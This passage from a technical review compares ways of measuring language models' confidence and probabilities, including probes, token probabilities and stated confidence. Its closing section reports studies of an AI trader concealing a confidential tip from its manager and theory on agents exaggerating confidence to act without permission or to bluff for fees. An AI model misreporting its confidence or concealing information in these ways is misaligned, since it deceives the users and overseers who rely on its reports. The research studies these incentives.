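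CCS is less suitable for recovering degrees of belief. If a model assigned a statement a 70% probability, probe outputs of 0.7 for the statement and 0.3 for its negation would give a loss of 0.09, and the probe could reduce this to zero by outputting 1 and 0.

A more basic weakness is that many properties other than truth obey the negation rule. Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2023), in *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery*, proved that for any yes-or-no property of the questions, a probe that detects it can achieve a perfect score, for example by answering "yes" to every question that mentions a cat and "no" to every other question. In one experiment, they added "Banana" or "Shed" at random to the end of prompts asking whether a movie review was positive. CCS then did no better than chance on the reviews, and many of its probes identified the added word perfectly. When the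 prompt included the opinion of a fictional reviewer called Alice, CCS found Alice's opinion instead. *LLM Probing with Contrastive Eigenproblems* (2025) similarly attributes much of CCS's uneven performance to datasets in which the paired texts differ in more than one prominent way, or in none.

Zhu, Yan and Griffiths (2025), in *Recovering Event Probabilities from Large Language Model Embeddings via Axiomatic Constraints*, applied the rule to probabilities between 0 and 1. They asked Gemma 2 9B 1,728 questions about the probabilities of dice events, such as rolling a 5, and another 1,728 about the complementary events, such as rolling anything other than a 5. They took the activations at the last token of each question, which they used as the question's *embedding*, and trained a second network to compress each embedding into ten numbers and reconstruct it from them.

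In alternate rounds of training, Zhu and colleagues flipped the sign of the first number, z, left the other nine alone, and had the network reconstruct the embedding of the complementary question. This pushes z to represent whatever reverses between an event and its complement, while the other numbers represent what the two questions share, such as the number of dice. Log odds change sign between an event and its complement. For example, a probability of 80% has log odds of ln 4 ≈ 1.39, and its complement has log odds of −1.39. The researchers therefore treated z as log odds and converted it to a probability. The training used neither the true probabilities nor the model's stated ones.

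These are the results for 480 new questions and their complements. Incoherence is the average distance between 1 and the sum of the two probabilities.

| Source of the probabilities | Incoherence | Correlation with the truth | Average squared error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stated by the model | 0.137 | 0.73 | 0.093 |
| Stated, each pair divided by its sum | 0.002 | 0.71 | 0.101 |
| Recovered from z | 0.038 | 0.73 | 0.101 |
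| Same network, trained without the sign flip | 0.346 | 0.72 | 0.114 |
| Linear probe trained on true probabilities | 0.854 | −0.13 | 0.465 |

The recovered probabilities were much more coherent than the stated ones, but dividing each stated pair by its sum worked at least as well and did not require the activations. The differences in accuracy between the stated and recovered probabilities were too small to be meaningful. The two also had a correlation of 0.90, so the method seems to have recovered much the same estimates that the model gives when asked. Letting the model reason about both events in one prompt improved coherence and accuracy.

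The rule also doesn't determine the scale of the probabilities. If z changes sign for the complementary event, so does 2z, but when z is 1, using z gives a probability of 73% and using 2z gives 88%. Zhu and colleagues chose the scale themselves. The linear probe in the last row fitted its training questions almost perfectly, probably because it had about as many weights as questions, but it failed on new dice.

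### Predicting answers without sampling them

In *Eliciting Numerical Predictive Distributions of LLMs Without Autoregression*, Piskorz, Kobalczyk and van der Schaar (2026) gave Llama 2 7B a series of numbers, sampled 100 predictions of the next one, and trained a probe to estimate the distribution of these predictions from the model's activations at the end of the series. The probe estimated seven *quantiles*, which are values that a given percentage of the predictions fall below. If 75% of a model's inflation predictions fall below 3%, the 75% quantile is 3% and the implied probability of inflation above 3% is 25%.

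To learn a quantile τ, the probe minimizes the *pinball loss*. For an estimate q and a sampled prediction y, this is

the larger of τ × (y − q) and (1 − τ) × (q − y)

If the probe's estimate of the 90% quantile is 10, a sample of 12 gives a loss of 0.9 × 2 = 1.8 and a sample of 8 gives a loss of 0.1 × 2 = 0.2. An estimate that is too low has nine times the loss of one that is too high by the same amount, so the average loss is lowest when nine samples fall below the estimate for every one above it.

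The probe's 90% intervals, which run from the 5% to the 95% quantile, should contain 90% of the model's predictions. They did for artificial series like those in the training data, but less reliably for unfamiliar series.

| Training data | Test data | Predictions inside the 90% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Artificial series | New artificial series | about 91% |
| Real series from 31 datasets | New series from the same datasets | 88.5% |
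| Real series | Series from other real datasets | 82.1% |
| Artificial series | Real series | 67.7% |

A similar probe, trained to estimate the average prediction, predicted the actual next value about as well as the average of 20 to 25 samples. A probe reduces the need for sampling only after training, which itself requires many samples, and each language model needs its own probe.

The percentages in the table measure how well the probe predicts the model's answers, not whether the actual next number falls inside the interval. The probe therefore has the same limitation as sampling, which is that a model's answers may vary too little to reflect its uncertainty.

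Activations also predict how much a model's written answers will vary. In *The Answer-Basin Representation Hypothesis*, Yu, Li and colleagues (2026) trained probes on the activations at the end of a question, before the model began to answer. Given two new school mathematics problems, the probes correctly picked the one with more consistent answers 75% to 78% of the time. *Predicting Future Behaviors in Reasoning Models Enables Better Steering* (2026) found that activations partway through a model's reasoning carry information about how likely a given behavior is later.

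### Probing a forecaster

Probes trained on outcomes are optimized for accuracy. Sarfati, Tiwari and colleagues (2026) studied Eternis-Forecaster 8B, a version of Qwen3-8B trained to forecast, in *What LLM Forecasters Know but Don't Say*. For each open-ended question, such as which court would hold a rapper's first hearing, the model reasoned, gave an answer and stated its confidence. Most questions came with news articles. The researchers trained probes on tens of thousands of these forecasts to predict whether the answer would prove correct, then tested them on ten answers to each of 302 new questions. They repeated the experiment with two general-purpose models, GLM-4.7-Flash and GLM-4.5-Air.

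| Model | ECE, stated | ECE, probe | AUROC, stated | AUROC, probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Eternis-Forecaster 8B | 0.093 | 0.044 | 0.758 | 0.756 |
| GLM-4.7-Flash | 0.287 | 0.054 | 0.669 | 0.768 |
| GLM-4.5-Air | 0.255 | 0.102 | 0.691 | 0.783 |

The probes were better calibrated for all three models, but for the specialist forecaster they ranked answers no better than its stated confidence did. When its stated confidence was about 93%, the forecaster was right 70% of the time, and when it was 75%, the forecaster was right 44% of the time. Correcting the stated numbers with the same training data might have removed much of the probe's advantage. In a separate test on mathematics, Sarfati and colleagues made this correction for a model trained to state calibrated confidence. The corrected numbers had an ECE of 0.125, slightly better than the probe's 0.143.

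Correcting the scale could not explain the better ranking for the GLM models. The advantage remained for GLM-4.5-Air when the researchers removed cases in which its reasoning had already stated a probability. A similar check on GLM-4.7-Flash left too few cases for a clear result.

The researchers tested how much the written reasoning mattered by putting an empty reasoning section into the reply of a 32-billion-parameter version of the forecaster, which forced it to answer at once. This forced answer matched the model's most common reasoned answer on 67% of questions. Average confidence with and without reasoning correlated at 0.90 across questions, and reasoning raised accuracy by only 1.9 percentage points. On two sets of less familiar questions, the answers matched 64% and 56% of the time.

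The forecasts were therefore largely fixed before the reasoning began. Some of the mismatches would probably have occurred anyway, because the 8B model's answers after reasoning often differ from one another. But the result may be specific to this task. The 8B model was right at least 86% of the time when the articles contained the answer and at most 33% of the time when they didn't, so much of the task was finding an answer in the text. The result is compatible with Smolin and Wilder's finding that reasoning accounted for about half the variance in a model's reports on a single case. A correlation across questions can be high because some questions are much harder than others, even if confidence varies a lot between attempts at the same question.

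Another experiment removed one news article at a time or added a misleading one, giving 1,792 comparisons. The probe's output moved in the same direction as the model's stated probability in 83.6% of them. In 107 cases, removing an article changed the stated probability by more than five percentage points but did not change the written reasoning beyond its normal variation. The probe's output matched the direction of the change in 78.5% of these.

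Sarfati and colleagues call the probe a lie detector, which is too strong, because reasoning that omits an influence is not necessarily a lie. The 84% also measures agreement with the model's own report rather than with events. Still, this agreement shows that the probe responds to evidence in much the same way as the forecast does, including evidence whose influence does not appear in the reasoning.

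### Whether the model uses what the probe finds

The main objection to probes is that a probe trained on correct answers may add information that the model does not use. Suppose a model is right on 60% of questions about sport and 30% of questions about elections, but states 50% for all of them. Its activations will reveal the subject of each question, so a probe trained on past results could learn to answer 60% for sport and 30% for elections. The probe would be perfectly calibrated, even though the model might not contain either number. This matters when the goal is to find the probability that guides the model's behavior, rather than just to get a good forecast.

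Something like this may have happened in the forecasting study. Probes that used only the activations at the end of the prompt already had an AUROC of about 0.76, as high as the final probe's. They could have been measuring how hard the question was, since their input did not include the particular answer.

Probes can also memorize. *Probing Classifiers* (Belinkov, 2021) describes a check by Hewitt and Liang, who trained probes on random labels that could be learned only by memorizing them. *Response-Relevant Information Is Not Sufficient for Neural Training-State Equivalence* (2026) cites a probe that was 97.5% accurate on a real linguistic task and 91.9% accurate on the random-label version. Even when a probe finds real information, the model may not use it, because activations can contain leftovers from earlier processing, as *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) notes.

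One reply is to train the probe without correct answers. Zhu and colleagues' method used no labels, so it cannot have learned the true odds of dice from them, and Piskorz and colleagues' probe learned only from the model's own predictions. But CCS shows that a probe trained without labels may find something other than what was intended. Training a probe, with or without labels, also does not show that the model uses what the probe finds.

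Labels don't guarantee that a probe detects the intended property either. Yu and colleagues trained probes on pairs of wrong answers, labelled only by which answer the model gave more probability. On new questions, these probes still tended to choose the correct answer. A probe that seems to detect correctness may therefore be detecting how much probability the model gives an answer, which is the quantity that sampling measures. But probability is unlikely to explain everything these probes detect. In *The Confidence Manifold*, Cho, Wu and colleagues (2026) found that probes did far better than semantic entropy on questions about popular misconceptions, though only about as well on ordinary questions. Their probes transferred poorly, with an AUROC of 0.39 to 0.66 when trained on one dataset and tested on others, compared with 0.73 to 0.91 after training on several datasets together.

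A stronger reply is to change the activations and see whether the model's behavior changes. Tiwari, Davis and colleagues (2026), in *Decodability is Not Causality*, did this with a probe for truth in Gemma 2 9B. They split the activations into thousands of features and ranked them twice, by how closely they matched the probe's weights and by how strongly they affected the model's choice of "True" or "False". Only about 12% of the top features were on both lists. Removing features on both lists changed up to 27% of the model's answers, compared with 6% for the same number of features that ranked high only for matching the probe, and 1% for random features. Part of what the probe detected therefore affected the answers, but the probe's weights alone could not show which part.

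Miao and Ungar (2026), in *Closing the Confidence-Faithfulness Gap in Large Language Models*, compared two probes on the same small models. One predicted how often the model answered a question correctly in 50 attempts, and the other predicted its stated confidence. The probes' weights pointed in almost unrelated directions. Adding or subtracting a confidence direction in the activations of Llama 3.1 8B moved its average stated confidence on mathematics problems from 45% to as high as 86% or as low as 18%. Miao and Ungar conclude that models contain information about their accuracy but fail to use it when stating their confidence. They then adjusted the activations until the stated confidence matched the accuracy probe's estimate, which improved calibration by a factor of four to seven. This doesn't show that the model would have acted on the probe's estimate without the adjustment.

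This kind of evidence is still missing for probabilities of events. Zhu and colleagues left interventions on z to future work, and Sarfati and colleagues changed the articles in the prompt rather than the activations. A direct test could, for example, raise the model's internal estimate of the probability of a rate cut, then check whether the model accepts worse odds on a bet that rates will be cut and changes its mortgage advice to match.

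## How indirect estimates compare with stated confidence

Different ways of asking a model directly for its confidence give different results, so any comparison with an indirect estimate depends partly on how the researcher asks.

### Ways of asking directly

The usual way to get a model's stated confidence is to have it give an answer and a percentage in the same reply. Alternatively, the researcher can show the model its answer and ask whether it is true, which is called *P(True)*. In some studies the model replies with a percentage, while in others the researcher divides the token probability of "Yes" by the combined probability of "Yes" and "No". The Yes/No version is partly indirect, because the researcher asks the question directly but the model never writes a number.

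*On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models* (2026) describes another hybrid. The method starts the model's confidence report with "0." and averages over the possible next digits, weighted by their probabilities, counting each digit as the midpoint of its range. If the model gives "8" a probability of 60% and "7" a probability of 40%, the estimate is 0.6 × 0.85 + 0.4 × 0.75 = 0.81.

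The meaning of a model's stated confidence also depends on when the model is asked for it. *CALIBER* (2026) points out that a model asked before it reasons is estimating whether it can solve the problem, while one asked afterwards is estimating whether a particular answer is right. For example, a model that solves 60% of a certain kind of problem could correctly say 60% before reasoning and 95% after finding an answer it can check.

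Models can also express confidence in words. Liu and Cohan (2026), in *Can LLMs Use Linguistic Uncertainty Markers to Reliably Reflect Intrinsic Confidence?*, tested whether a model uses a phrase such as "it is likely" for a consistent level of confidence. They had 13 models answer questions from 11 datasets, measured the confidence behind each sentence as the share of repeated answers that did not contradict it, and averaged these shares for each phrase. When they used the averages to predict the confidence behind new sentences, the typical error ranged across models from 0.08 to 0.16 within the same dataset and from 0.12 to 0.29 on other datasets. Most models ranked the phrases in a similar order across datasets, but for many this depended on counting sentences with no hedge as one of the phrases. Without those sentences, Qwen3-32B's average rank correlation between datasets fell from 0.88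 to 0.27. Converting a model's "probably" into a percentage therefore requires a separate conversion for each kind of task.

The quality of stated percentages varies widely among current models. *ConfidenceBench* (2026) tested 15 frontier models on 200 questions. Two had better Brier scores than the human tester, but several did worse than a calibrated random guesser. The most accurate model was not the best calibrated. Calibration generally improved with model size and more reasoning, though newer models were not always better. Small models are much worse. *Distilling Self-Consistency into Verbal Confidence* (2026) reports that post-trained models with 3 to 9 billion parameters state nearly maximum confidence more than 90% of the time, whether or not they are right.

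### What a fair comparison needs

Both methods should estimate the chance that the same answer is correct. If a model answers "St Louis" and states 80% confidence, the researcher should compare the 80% with the token probability or sampling frequency of "St Louis", even if the official answer or the model's most common answer is a different city.

Indirect estimates and stated confidence should also be compared on the same questions. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* (2025) warns against comparing Brier scores between sets of questions with different base rates. A forecaster who always predicts the base rate scores 0.25 on events that happen half the time, but 0.05 × 0.95 = 0.0475 on events that happen 5% of the time. *Can LLMs Predict the Future?* (2026) asked models for probabilities on 3,000 questions from the prediction market Polymarket. To avoid this problem, it compares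 two models only on questions that both answered. It also compares each model with a constant forecast of the base rate.

Errors in the answer key can distort the result too, because a confident correct answer marked wrong looks like overconfidence. In *An Analysis of Training-Free Self-Reported Confidence in Language Models*, Meyer, Rossi and colleagues (2026) checked every answer their automatic marking counted as wrong, found that seven were right, and dropped one question whose answer was disputed. This raised the measured accuracy of their two models from 86% and 88% to 91% and 92%.

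Finally, the researcher should give both methods the same resources. If the indirect method uses ten calls to the model, the researcher should compare it with the average of ten stated probabilities as well as with a single one. If the researcher recalibrates one method on questions with known answers, they should do the same for the other.

### How the instruction can reverse the result

An answer's token probability depends on all the text before it, including the instructions. Kim and Kang (2026), in *Same Answer, Different Confidence*, measured how much this affects comparisons with stated confidence. They tested five open models with 7 to 9 billion parameters on four sets of questions, which gave 20 settings with 734 to 1,155 questions each. Each model gave a short answer and stated the probability that the answer was correct. Kim and Kang then kept both fixed and measured the answer's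 token probability after different prompts, correcting for the answer's length.

The table shows the average AUROC.

| Prompt before the answer | Token probability | Stated confidence |
|---|---|---|
| The question, followed by "Answer:" | 0.568 | 0.702 |
| The same, with "Answer:" moved to the start of the model's reply | 0.549 | 0.702 |
| The same, with an instruction to give only a short guess | 0.721 | 0.702 |
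| The original request for a guess and its probability | 0.757 | 0.702 |

Stated confidence did better with the first two prompts and token probability with the last two. Between the first prompt and the last, which method did better clearly changed in 8 of the 20 settings, and it changed in 5 more by amounts within the margin of error. Most of the difference came from the instruction to give a short guess, which doesn't mention confidence. This is probably because an assistant model given only a question tends to reply in a full sentence. The probability of "Paris" alone then partly measures how likely the model is to answer in one word.

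When Kim and Kang compared calibration, the better method also changed in 8 settings. The token probabilities had almost the same average ECE after the first and last prompts (0.309 and 0.308), but their average value was 0.149 after the first, where it was usually too low, and 0.732 after the last, where it was always too high. Calibration therefore tended to look better after the first prompt on hard questions and after the last prompt on easy ones.

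When a model is judging its own answers, Kim and Kang recommend reading the token probability after the prompt that produced the answer. The effect also appeared in four larger models with up to 72 billion parameters. It was weaker when the models chose from listed options, and there the method with the better AUROC never changed. None of the models reasoned before answering, so the results may not hold for models that do.

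Stated confidence also depends on how an answer is worded. When Kim and Kang gave the model a correct answer to rate, changing it from one accepted name to another raised the stated confidence by 0.11 on average. Replacing a correct answer with another model's wrong answer lowered it by only 0.06, and in 46% of these pairs the model gave both answers the same confidence.

### Results on factual questions

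Meyer and colleagues used 99 trivia questions to compare four estimates of how likely an answer from DeepSeek Flash or Claude Sonnet 5 was to be correct. Each model stated its confidence along with its answer, and in a second call it wrote a probability that the answer was true. The researchers then asked each question three more times and counted how many new answers matched the original. The fourth estimate was the average of the stated confidence and the share of new answers that matched.

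| Model | Estimate | Brier score | ECE | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek Flash | Stated with the answer | 0.042 | 0.029 | 0.956 |
| DeepSeek Flash | P(True) | 0.132 | 0.133 | 0.920 |
| DeepSeek Flash | Agreement | 0.057 | 0.064 | 0.765 |
| DeepSeek Flash | Average of stated and agreement | 0.040 | 0.032 | 0.973 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | Stated with the answer | 0.049 | 0.048 | 0.937 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | P(True) | 0.061 | 0.075 | 0.959 |
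| Claude Sonnet 5 | Agreement | 0.148 | 0.144 | 0.790 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | Average of stated and agreement | 0.069 | 0.075 | 0.926 |

Stated confidence separated right answers from wrong ones far better than agreement did. Using the model's overall accuracy as its confidence in every answer would have given a Brier score of 0.083 for DeepSeek and 0.074 for Claude. DeepSeek's P(True) and Claude's agreement both scored worse than that. All three repeats matched the original wrong answer in four of DeepSeek's nine errors and two of Claude's eight.

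With so few errors, small differences in the table mean little. The test also put agreement at a disadvantage, because three repeats can produce only four different values. The researchers matched answers with the same automatic rule that had marked some right answers as wrong, so they may have counted some rewordings as disagreement. The stated numbers also depended on wording. Rephrasing the P(True) question, or asking for the chance that the answer was wrong, changed the result by 0.04 to 0.08 on average and moved 4% to 9% of answers across a threshold of 80%.

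Agreement did better than stated confidence in a test with older models and harder questions. *Calibrating Verbalized Confidence with Self-Generated Distractors* (Wang and Stengel-Eskin, 2025) tested GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash on 1,000 questions sampled from SimpleQA, a set of factual questions chosen to be difficult for the leading models of the time.

| Estimate | ECE, GPT-4.1 | AUROC, GPT-4.1 | ECE, Gemini | AUROC, Gemini |
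|---|---|---|---|---|
| P(True), from "Yes" and "No" tokens | 0.547 | 0.644 | 0.409 | 0.617 |
| List of guesses with stated probabilities | 0.338 | 0.632 | 0.535 | 0.566 |
| Token probability of the whole answer | 0.263 | 0.800 | 0.098 | 0.773 |
| Agreement among ten answers | 0.220 | 0.750 | 0.170 | 0.748 |

Both indirect estimates were better calibrated than both direct ones and ranked answers better. Agreement took ten calls, while P(True) took only one besides the answer, so that comparison was unequal. However, the token probability of the answer took no extra calls and also did better than P(True).

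The two studies differ in their models, the difficulty of their questions, the number of repeats and the form of the direct question, so we can't tell from them which of these decides the result. In particular, Wang and Stengel-Eskin's table does not include the estimate that did so well for Meyer and colleagues, a percentage stated along with a single answer.

### Choices, market news and forecasts

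Sometimes the aim is to predict what the model itself will do. Sun and Zhang (2026), in *From Model Choice to Model Belief*, had GPT-4o play a shopper choosing between two brands of diapers, Pampers and Huggies, or buying neither. Huggies always cost 30 cents each, while the price of Pampers varied from 25 to 40 cents. They asked the model 1,000 times at each of the 16 prices. It almost always chose Pampers when they were cheaper than Huggies, and its choices generally shifted toward Huggies as the price of Pampers rose. When they instead asked for the probability of buying each brand, the model gave Pampers between 42% and 49% at every price.

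The stated probabilities were therefore poor predictions of the model's choices. The model may have interpreted the request as being about shoppers in general rather than its own choices. Sun and Zhang didn't compare either set of numbers with real sales, so the study doesn't show which was closer to human behavior.

Token probabilities predicted the choices well because, at a temperature of 1, the average probability of a brand's token at the point where the model names a brand must equal that brand's long-run share of the choices. Each run provides more information when the token probability is recorded than when only the choice is. If the model gives Pampers 70% every time, one run is enough to show this, whereas counting choices takes many. To estimate the effect of price to within 10% with 95% reliability, Sun and Zhang needed 5 runs per price with token probabilities and 93 with counts.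 For GPT-5.2, token probabilities reduced the number of runs by a factor of about six.

Chen, Didisheim and Somoza (2025) argue in *Out of the (Black)Box* that token probabilities are more reliable than stated confidence. They gave GPT-3.5 and GPT-4o 10,000 news articles about large companies and asked whether the company's share price rose or fell that day. They then sorted the articles into groups by each measure of confidence. The table shows how often the model was right. GPT-3.5 repeated the same few percentages so often that its stated confidence produced only two groups.

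| Confidence | GPT-3.5, token | GPT-3.5, stated | GPT-4o, token | GPT-4o, stated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lowest group | 50.1% | 51.7% | 49.4% | 47.9% |
| Second group | 52.4% | – | 52.2% | 48.9% |
| Third group | 54.7% | – | 58.1% | 54.3% |
| Highest group | 65.7% | 54.9% | 68.4% | 68.5% |

Token probabilities were clearly better than stated confidence for GPT-3.5. For GPT-4o, the highest groups were tied, and the one based on stated confidence contained more articles (3,097 against 2,490). The main reasons to doubt GPT-4o's stated confidence are therefore its other defects. It was exactly 0.6, 0.7 or 0.8 for 85% of the articles. Chen and colleagues also repeated the prompt 100 times for each of 500 articles on which the model was nearly undecided. Its stated confidence was 0.03 higher when it chose "A" (a rise) than when it chose "B".

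This was not quite a forecasting test, because the news and the price change came on the same day. The articles were also from 2013 to 2022, years that GPT-4o's training data probably covered.

Comparisons on real forecasting questions are scarcer, and those described earlier had mixed results. Direct questions mostly beat stories in Lu's test, while Sarfati and colleagues' probes ranked answers better than stated confidence did for two of three models. Training can also improve stated forecasts. *How Proper Scoring Rules Shape LLM Forecasting* (2026) trained versions of a model with different scoring rules as rewards and tested them on 965 new questions. Every trained version had a lower Brier score and ECE than the original. An indirect method that beats an ordinary model's stated forecasts might not beat the stated forecasts of a model trained this way.

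### Why averaging can help

Suppose a model states 90% confidence in an answer but gives that answer in only 60% of repeated attempts. The average of these two estimates is 75%. If the answer is right, the two estimates have squared errors of 0.01 and 0.16, which average 0.085, while the 75% estimate has a squared error of 0.0625. If the answer is wrong, the two squared errors are 0.81 and 0.36, which average 0.585, while the 75% estimate has a squared error of 0.5625. In both cases, the 75% estimate's squared error is 0.0225 lower than the average for the two original estimates. This reduction always equals a quarter of the squared gap between the two estimates, here 0.3² ÷ 4.

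Averaging the indirect estimate with the stated confidence is at least as good, on expected Brier score, as picking one of the two at random. It beats the better method only if their errors differ enough and neither is much worse than the other. If each estimate is typically off by 0.20 and the errors are independent, the average is typically off by 0.14. If both always make the same error, the average is still off by 0.20. If one is typically off by 0.10 and the other by 0.40, with independent errors, the average is off by about 0.21, which is worse than the first estimate alone. This may be why averaging made Claude's Brier score worse in Meyer and colleagues' test, where its agreement scored about three times as badly as its stated confidence. The researchers found no statistically reliable benefit from averaging for either model.

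*How Uncertainty Estimation Scales with Sampling in Reasoning Models* did find a benefit in a much larger test. It compared the methods on 17 tasks, using three open reasoning models with 8 to 30 billion parameters. The table shows AUROC.

| Subject | Stated, 1 answer | Stated, 8 answers | Agreement, 8 answers | Average of both, 2 answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | 0.713 | 0.814 | 0.794 | 0.842 |
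| Science and engineering | 0.738 | 0.783 | 0.755 | 0.802 |
| Humanities and other subjects | 0.685 | 0.726 | 0.713 | 0.749 |

Combining agreement between answers with stated confidence worked better with two answers than either measure alone did with eight. Two answers can only match or differ, so stated confidence adds finer distinctions between questions. The two measures were only weakly correlated when there were few answers, especially in mathematics, where combining them also helped most. As the number of answers grew, the measures became more alike and each extra answer added less. The exact weights hardly mattered, as long as both measures had some weight.

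Wang and Stengel-Eskin combined agreement among sampled answers with a correction for stated confidences that add up to more than 100%. They suspected that when a model has little information about a claim, seeing it in the prompt makes the model more likely to accept it. In their example, a model might give 60% to the claim that the actor Kang Ji-hwan was born in 1980 and, in a separate call, 60% to the claim that he was born in 1990. Their method asks about several such alternatives and, if the total exceeds 100%, divides each confidence by the total. If these were the only two candidates, 1980 would get 0.6 ÷ 1.2 = 50%. The method then averages this with the sampling frequency, so if the model answered "1980" in two of five attempts, the final estimate would be 45%.

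With ten calls per question, this reduced the ECE on SimpleQA to about 0.09 for both GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash. For GPT-4.1, that was less than half the ECE from agreement alone. For Qwen3-8B on easier trivia questions, it also did better than agreement among 100 answers.

### Where each method does better, and what it costs

Token probabilities most clearly outperform stated confidence in models that answer without reasoning. For models that reason first, *Reported Confidence in LLMs Tracks Commitment More Than Correctness* (2026) found that stated confidence separated right answers from wrong ones better than token probabilities did in four of seven combinations of model and test. This is probably because the models' uncertainty is spread over their reasoning. In base models, sampling frequencies can be well calibrated without any request for confidence.

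Stated confidence beat agreement on average in the 17-task comparison, but not on every subject. With eight answers per question, agreement had an AUROC of 0.90 on problems from AIME, a difficult mathematics competition, and stated confidence had 0.82. On law questions the figures were 0.67 and 0.59. The AIME result is uncertain because there were only 60 problems, and a simpler request for confidence narrowed the gap. More elaborate requests, such as telling the model to check its reasoning before giving a number, helped little or not at all overall.

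The purpose of the estimate also matters. Token probabilities predicted GPT-4o's diaper choices much better than its stated probabilities did. But in Smolin and Wilder's tests, the stated probability alone gave over 90% of the achievable performance in predicting the best models' other answers. This may be because their models reasoned first and judged the probability of an event, whereas GPT-4o had to predict its own choices.

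The methods also differ in how many calls they need beyond the one that produces the answer, and in what access they require.

| Method | Extra calls per question | Access |
|---|---|---|
| Confidence stated with the answer | 0 | Text |
| P(True) | 1 | Text or token probabilities |
| Token probability of the answer | 0 | Token probabilities |
| Agreement among ten answers | 9 | Text |
| Stated confidence averaged with agreement | 1 or more | Text |
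| Correction using alternative answers, plus agreement | About 10 | Text; better with token probabilities |
| Probe | 0 after training | Activations |

A reasoning model has to reason through the question again for each repeated answer, which can take thousands of tokens, while stating a percentage adds only a few. *From Hidden States to Stated Confidence* (2026) estimates that agreement methods take roughly ten times as much computation as a single answer. It proposes training a probe to estimate whether a reasoning model's answers are correct, then training the model to state the probe's estimates as its own confidence. The probe is needed only during training, and users can then ask the model for a percentage in the ordinary way.

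## Whether indirect questions are harder to game

A model *games* a question when its answer makes the measured probability differ from the one that guides its behavior. Indirect questions might be harder to game because a model can state a false probability in a single reply, but to mislead someone who also looks at its bets, estimates and stories, it would have to distort those too. How much harder depends on what causes the distortion.

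### Three causes of distortion

Training can make a model overconfident without giving it any reason to mislead, because most tests reward a confident guess over an admission of uncertainty. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) reports that DeepSeek-V3 gave three different wrong dates when asked three times for Adam Kalai's birthday and told to answer only if it knew. Each date looked like a confident answer on its own, but the differences between them revealed the model's uncertainty.

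A model can also misreport deliberately to serve some goal. *From Deceptive Outputs to Deceptive Mechanisms* (2026) used a scenario in which an AI trader acts on a confidential tip about a merger and later has to answer a question about it in a report to a manager. Changing whether the manager already knew about the tip shifted the preference for concealing it by 59 percentage points in a Gemma model and 25 in a Qwen model. When the question was worded negatively, the shifts were only 8 points and 1 point. The models' preference therefore depended on whether a false answer could mislead anyone, but the size of the effect varied greatly with the wording.

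Finally, if developers reward a model for a good score, training favors anything that raises the score, including changes that don't affect the rest of the model's behavior. This is an example of *Goodhart's law*, the tendency of a measure to become less reliable once people use it as a target. It can happen even if the model has no information about the measure.

### When the report decides whether the model is used

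Under a proper scoring rule such as the Brier score, a forecaster that cares only about its score does best by reporting honestly. If an event's true chance is p, reporting q instead worsens the score by (q − p)² on average. But suppose an AI agent may act without permission only if it reports at least an 80% chance of success, and acting freely is worth as much to it as a 0.05 improvement in its score. If its true chance of success is 70%, raising the report to 80% worsens its average score by 0.01 but gains it the 0.05 from acting freely.

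The agent benefits from exaggerating whenever (0.8 − p)² is less than 0.05, or when p is between about 58% and 80%. It will report exactly 80% for every task in that range, so we can no longer tell those tasks apart from its reports.

Lovén, Do and colleagues (2026), in *The Behavioral Credibility Trilemma*, prove a general version of this result. If the agent's chance of approval depends on its report, and it values approval, no proper scoring rule keeps the true probability as its best report. Suppose the chance of approval equals the reported probability. With the Brier score, the best report is then

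q = p + w/2

where w is the value of approval relative to the weight on the score. If w is 0.1, the agent adds five percentage points to every report. A user who knew this could subtract the five points, except near 100%, where the reports bunch together. Subtraction does not work with a threshold, because many different probabilities produce the same report. Yet Lovén and colleagues show that, under certain conditions, a sharp threshold is the approval rule that serves the user best.

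Small exaggerations also take many outcomes to detect. If an agent reports 75% when its true chance is 70%, the gap reaches two standard errors only after about 340 outcomes. A ten-point exaggeration takes about 84.

The *credibility trilemma* in the paper's title is that an agent cannot fully achieve three goals at once if some tasks exceed what it can do reliably: choosing the most useful action, reporting calibrated confidence, and acting without permission. It can instead ask for permission when it is unsure, exaggerate its confidence, or choose safer but less useful actions. Experiments with three families of open models agreed with the theory's predictions.

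Lovén and colleagues describe a remedy that Yiling Chen and others proposed in 2014 for forecasters whose reports influence a decision. The decision maker chooses partly at random, giving every option some chance, and gives the forecast's score extra weight if the chosen option was unlikely to be picked. This restores the incentive to report honestly if the forecaster cares only about the score, but not if it also wants a particular decision.

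Scoring can also fail if the report affects whether anyone checks it. *How the Audit Rule Shapes Faithful Factor Explanations in LLMs* (2026) studied this problem in models' explanations of which factors influenced their answers. In a simulation with an ideal self-interested reporter and the Brier score, hiding factors was the best strategy in 39.7% of cases when the chance of an audit depended on the report. Honesty was always best when that chance did not depend on the report, and it was best in 98.4% of cases when every item had at least a 10% chance of an audit.

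Language models given a table of expected payoffs nearly always chose the report with the highest payoff, whether or not the report was true. When given only a description of the audit policy, they followed the incentives much less closely.

### The Confidence Game

Arghal, Sarkar and Saeedi Bidokhti combined both problems in the *Confidence Game*, where an agent's report affects both whether a user hires it and whether the user ever sees how well it would have done. The user has a task worth r when complete. They can do it themselves at a cost of e and be sure of success, or pay an AI agent a smaller fee, c, and risk failure. The agent knows whether its chance of success is high or low and reports one or the other. If hired, it earns the fee even if it fails.

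Hiring the agent is worthwhile if its chance of success exceeds

1 − (e − c)/r

If a task is worth $10 and costs $6 to do alone or $2 to delegate, delegating is as good as doing it alone when the agent has a 60% chance of success. The user doesn't know how able the agent is, or whether it is honest or *strategic*, meaning it reports whatever earns it the most in fees. The user learns about both from the agent's reports and results over two rounds, but sees a result only after hiring the agent.

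Arghal and colleagues prove that honest reporting is not an equilibrium, a situation where neither side could do better by changing only its own strategy. If the user expects every report to be honest, they will blame bad luck when an agent reports high confidence and then fails. A strategic agent with a hard task can therefore claim high confidence, collect the fee and keep its reputation. Failure can count as evidence of dishonesty only if the user expects some agents to bluff.

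How much a strategic agent bluffs depends on its reputation. If the user would still trust the agent after a failure, it bluffs on every hard task. If a single failure would end that trust, an agent that cares enough about the current fee still always bluffs, while a more patient one bluffs only sometimes. The patient agent bluffs more often when the user trusts it more, because it takes stronger evidence to destroy that trust. In the theory, a strategic agent can also understate its chances on easy tasks, but only if the user thinks most agents are strategic.

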